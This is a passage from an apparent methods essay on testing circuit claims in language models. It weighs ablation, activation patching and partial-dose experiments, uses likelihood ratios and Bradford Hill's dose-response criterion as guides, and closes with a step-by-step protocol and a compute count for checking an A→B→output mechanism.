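Ablating u causes a loss of 2 in all four cases, so it cannot distinguish them. Setting u to 0.5 identifies the threshold and the joint requirement, but the relay and the bystander both give 1. Freezing d prevents the loss in the relay and the threshold case but has no effect in the bystander and the joint requirement, so this test alone cannot separate the cases within either pair. The two results together distinguish all four mechanisms.

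Ablating d alone leaves the output unchanged if d is a bystander and lowers it by 2 in the other three cases. Ablating each component in turn would therefore identify the bystander, but u and d would appear equally important in the relay, the threshold case and the joint requirement. The four later heads tested in the astronomy model look much like bystanders, because they changed with Head 3 but carried little of its effect.

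The two tests don't identify a mechanism uniquely, either. If d is a bystander and y = 2u², then y is 0.5 at the half dose and freezing d prevents none of the loss, as in the joint requirement. Ablating d distinguishes these two cases, because it doesn't change y for the bystander but lowers y by 2 for the joint requirement. The threshold could also lie between d and the outcome instead of between u and d. Then d would be 0.5 at the half dose instead of 0, so recording d during the run would distinguish these cases.

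With real measurements, the experimenter also needs enough prompts to distinguish 0.5 from 1. If the outcome at the half dose has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, 100 independent prompts give a standard error of 0.1, so the gap of 0.5 is five standard errors. With ten prompts, it is only about 1.6 standard errors.

### How much is a passed test worth?

A test supports a claim to the extent that the claim makes the result more likely than its rivals do. The likelihood ratio measures this:

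likelihood ratio = (probability of the result if the claim is right) / (probability of the result if it is wrong)

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose an experimenter puts the odds of a relay at 1 to 1. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result the relay predicts | Probability if right | Probability if wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a pass | Belief after a fail |
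|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The response rises smoothly with the dose | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |
| y is between 0.8 and 1.2 at an untested half dose | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 83% | 6% |
| Freezing d prevents at least 80% of the loss | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.0 | 86% | 11% |

A smooth rise is weak evidence for the claim because many mechanisms produce one, including damage that grows with the dose. It is still worth checking for, because its absence would be much stronger evidence against the claim, lowering the experimenter's belief from 50% to 20%.

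The numerical prediction is stronger evidence because it could easily have failed. The 0.20 in the table is based on the assumption that the rival mechanisms' predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 2, so one fifth of them fall in a band 0.4 wide. With four times as many prompts, the measurement error would halve and the experimenter could predict a value between 0.9 and 1.1. Only a tenth of the rival predictions would fall in that band, and the likelihood ratio would double to 9.5.

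These likelihood ratios depend on which alternative explanations are plausible. A bystander should also give a value of 1 at the half dose, so a pass does not distinguish it from a relay. If the bystander explanation accounts for half the probability that the claim is wrong, the probability of a pass when the claim is wrong rises from 0.20 to 0.575, and the likelihood ratio falls from 4.8 to 1.7. The freezing test is then far more useful, because a bystander should give a mediated fraction of 0.

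The experimenter also has to make the prediction before seeing the half-dose result. Someone who chooses between a line, an S-curve and a threshold afterwards will nearly always find one that fits, whichever mechanism is right, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. To guard against this, Ahmad and colleagues fixed their list of downstream directions before they ran any dose, and fixed their lines before they ran the held-out doses.

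### Bradford Hill's biological gradient

Epidemiologists have argued about the value of dose-response curves for decades. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill gave the classic defence in his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, which listed nine aspects to consider when judging whether an association between an exposure and a disease is causal. The fifth was a "biological gradient", or dose-response curve. Hill thought that the steady rise in lung cancer deaths with the number of cigarettes smoked added a great deal to the simpler finding that smokers die of lung cancer more often than non-smokers.

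Hill's figures for British doctors were unusually regular. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 among non-smokers, 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, and 1.39 among those who smoked 15 to 24. If smokers in the two bands averaged the midpoints, 7.5 and 19.5 cigarettes a day, a straight line through the first two rates predicts 1.37 for the third. This close match is stronger evidence for a proportional response than the rise in rates alone.

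Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, object that a steady gradient is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a causal relation. It isn't necessary because some causes have thresholds. DES, a synthetic oestrogen once given to pregnant women, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters, but the risk jumped once instead of rising steadily with the dose, possibly because every dose in use was high enough to have the maximum effect. A gradient isn't sufficient because a hidden third factor with its own gradient can produce one. Down syndrome becomes more common with each successive birth, but only because mothers are older when they have later children.

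This second problem affects medical guidelines too. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, rates observational studies higher when they find a dose-response gradient, on the grounds that a gradient makes confounding less likely. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, doubt that this is justified. If heavier drinkers also live in more crowded homes, for example, tuberculosis can rise steadily with drinking even if alcohol has no effect on it.

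If the experimenter tests every prompt at every dose, hidden differences between prompts can't produce the dose-response gradient. But a larger dose may also affect similar features more or do more general damage, and either could produce a smooth curve unrelated to the proposed mechanism.

Thresholds are a problem for the dose-response criterion in both fields. *Applying the Bradford Hill criteria in the 21st century* argues that most biological dose-response curves aren't straight lines and that their shape can vary between studies. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) offers a more useful version, which accepts either a steady rise or a curve "predicted by a substantive theory". A threshold then supports a claim that predicted one and counts against a claim that predicted a straight line.

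Rothman and Greenland describe two theories, with opposite predictions, of why women who took oestrogen after the menopause had more cancers of the womb lining. If oestrogen caused the cancers, the risk should tend to rise with longer use. Critics suggested instead that oestrogen caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor who then found cancers that already existed. Under this detection theory, the association should be strongest in women who had just started, because bleeding tends to begin early. Among recent users, the association was equally strong after short and long use. Rothman and Greenland take this to refute the detection theory for all but a small fraction of cases. But the association didn't rise with longer use either, so the result is better evidence against the detection theory than for a gradient.

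### When ablation is enough

If every step in a circuit is linear, the extra tests add much less, because half a dose always produces half the loss and a component's effect doesn't depend on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the 2020 study of gender bias found nearly equal noising and denoising effects for attention heads, as expected when prompts differ by a single pronoun. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by each effect on a task from the same study, the rank correlation was only 0.60.

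Linearity doesn't make the route obvious. Suppose that d gets its value from another component, w, and that

y = 2u + 2d − 2, with d = w

If u and w are both 1 on the clean prompt, ablating u costs 2 and ablating d costs 2, just as in the relay, although u has no influence on d. An experimenter can discover this without an extra run by recording d while ablating u, since d stays at 1. In a linear circuit, that recording also gives the size of the indirect effect:

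effect through d = (loss from ablating d) × (change in d when u is ablated) / (change in d when d is ablated)

In the relay this gives 2 × 1/1 = 2, and in the circuit with w it gives 2 × 0/1 = 0. If ablating u lowered d from 1 to 0.4, the effect through d would be 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. So when the circuit is linear, two ablations and a recording are enough to calculate the effect through d. For an attention head, whose output is a vector, the calculation works only if both ablations change the output in the same direction.

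One denoising run and one partial dose are a quick check for nonlinearity and interactions. λ = +½ is a better partial dose than the midpoint between the clean and counterfactual values (λ = 0). At λ = +½, a linear response produces a quarter of the full loss and a steep S-curve almost none, whereas at the midpoint a line and an S-curve centred there both produce exactly half. If the loss at λ = +½ is close to a quarter and the noising and denoising effects agree, further doses are unlikely to change the conclusion for that pair of prompts. Prompts that differ more may still reveal an interaction.

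### Tests that share prompts and directions

An experimenter can multiply the likelihood ratios of tests only if the tests are independent, meaning that passing one doesn't make a wrong claim more likely to pass the next. Suppose two tests each have a likelihood ratio of 4.75 (0.95 / 0.20). If they are independent, passing both gives 4.75 × 4.75 = 22.6 and raises the experimenter's belief in the claim from 50% to 96%. But if a wrong claim that has passed the first test has a 60% chance of passing the second, the second ratio is only 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.6. The combined ratio is 7.5, and the belief rises to 88%.

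Tests of the same circuit often share their most likely sources of error, such as a direction that acts through a dormant pathway or prompts built from a few templates.

Ahmad and colleagues tested new half-step doses in their true-or-false experiment, but they used the same statements they had used to fit the lines. A good prediction therefore gives evidence about the shape of the response on those statements, but little about whether the line would hold on others.

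Measurements can also overlap by definition. Ahmad and colleagues compared the slopes with a weight measure that also tracks each component's contribution in the clean model, and that contribution equals the slope plus a constant. When they refitted the slopes without the clean runs, the rank correlations stayed between 0.43 and 0.83, but they acknowledge that refitting doesn't remove the overlap.

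Hill had a similar concern about repeated studies. In his example, researchers asked people admitted to hospital with a perforated ulcer about recent domestic crises and compared them with people admitted for a hernia operation. Someone whose marriage has just collapsed still has to go to hospital with a perforated ulcer but may postpone a hernia operation, so the ulcer patients would report more crises even if stress had no effect on ulcers. Repeating the study the same way would give the same misleading answer, so Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods.

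Ahmad and colleagues tried a different method, disturbing the core with a perturbation they had trained without true-or-false labels. The same downstream directions responded. The response also appeared in the base versions of the four models, before instruction tuning. These results make it less likely that swapping activations between paired prompts created the effect, but they are not independent of the original result because they share its task and answer position.

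### Counting the runs

Compute is usually measured in forward passes, each of which is one run of the model on one prompt. The table lists the number of patched passes per prompt for n components at m doses. It leaves out the clean and counterfactual runs, which all the experiments share. Components in the same layer can't act on one another, so the pairs include only heads from different layers.

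| Experiment | Formula | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate each component | n | 144 | 1,024 |
| Noise and denoise each component | 2n | 288 | 2,048 |
| Give each component four doses | mn | 576 | 4,096 |
| Change each component with each later one frozen | up to n(n − 1)/2 | 9,504 | 507,904 |
| Do the same at four doses | up to mn(n − 1)/2 | 38,016 | 2,031,616 |

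Measuring how much each component interacts with the rest of the model takes only twice as much compute as ablation. The interaction, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues define it, needs four forward passes, two of which are the unpatched runs. Dose-response curves for every component are also feasible. Testing all pairs takes much more compute, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Exact patching of all the heads in Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on the slowest task in *Slaying the Hydra*. At that speed, freezing every later head in turn would take about 33 days at a single dose.

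According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, exact methods that account for every interaction are intractable in current models. Gradient estimates take less compute, but they assume a linear response, so they are better suited to choosing which pairs to test.

These totals are a reason not to test every pair, but a circuit claim already specifies which pairs matter. The protocol below takes 11 patched passes per prompt for one claim, including four control components. That is 5,500 passes on 500 prompts, while ablating every head in GPT-2 small once on the same prompts takes 72,000. Compute is therefore a weak reason to stop at ablation when a claim is about a few named components.

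### A protocol for A → B → output

Before running anything, the experimenter records the outcome measure, the prompt pairs, the controls and the following predictions:

- the direction in which B should change when A takes its counterfactual value
- the smallest mediated fraction that would still support the claim
- the expected loss at two partial doses, with a margin of error

Suppose A is S-inhibition head 8.6 and B is name mover 9.9. Giving 8.6 its counterfactual value lowers the logit difference by 1.21. If the response is proportional, the drop should be about 0.30 at λ = +½ and 0.61 at λ = 0. If most of the effect runs through 9.9, the mediated fraction should be above 50%. The full effect of 8.6 is already known, so only the two intermediate drops and the mediated fraction would be predictions.

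The order of the tests matters because an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Give A its counterfactual value and record B.** If B doesn't change, the claim is refuted after one patched run per prompt. If B changes but the outcome doesn't, the experimenter should continue, because two opposing routes may cancel.
2. **Repeat the change with B frozen at its clean value.** Do the same with each of the four controls frozen instead.
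3. **Change B alone,** giving it the value it took in step 1.
4. **Give A the two partial doses,** once with B free and once with B frozen.
5. **Repeat the tests on new prompts,** with different wording and, if possible, a different kind of counterfactual.

Steps 2 and 3 have to be read together, because an interaction can make either one misleading.

| Loss prevented by freezing B | Loss from changing B alone | Interpretation |
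|---|---|---|
| Most | Most | B carries most of the effect |
| Little | Little | The claim is refuted |
| Little | Most | The outcome needs both B and another route from A |
| Most | Little | B or another route from A is enough by itself |

"Little" should mean that the whole 95% interval lies below the minimum set in advance. If the interval includes the minimum, the experiment needs more prompts. If freezing a control prevents about as much of the loss as freezing B, the result doesn't support B in particular.

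The partial doses come after the freezing tests because they test a narrower claim, that A acts on B linearly. If the response isn't proportional, the experimenter has to drop that claim, but B may still carry the effect. If the response curve still bends when B is frozen, the bend comes from a route that bypasses B. If the bend disappears, it depends on B and may indicate a component between A and B, as it did for head 11.10 in the IOI circuit.

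Enlarging B after a refutation changes the claim, so the new claim needs its own predictions and a fresh set of prompts. For example, if freezing 9.9 prevents only 20% of the loss, the experimenter might freeze all three name movers and find that this prevents 70%. That would be a useful discovery, but it supports a claim about the three name movers together rather than 9.9 alone.
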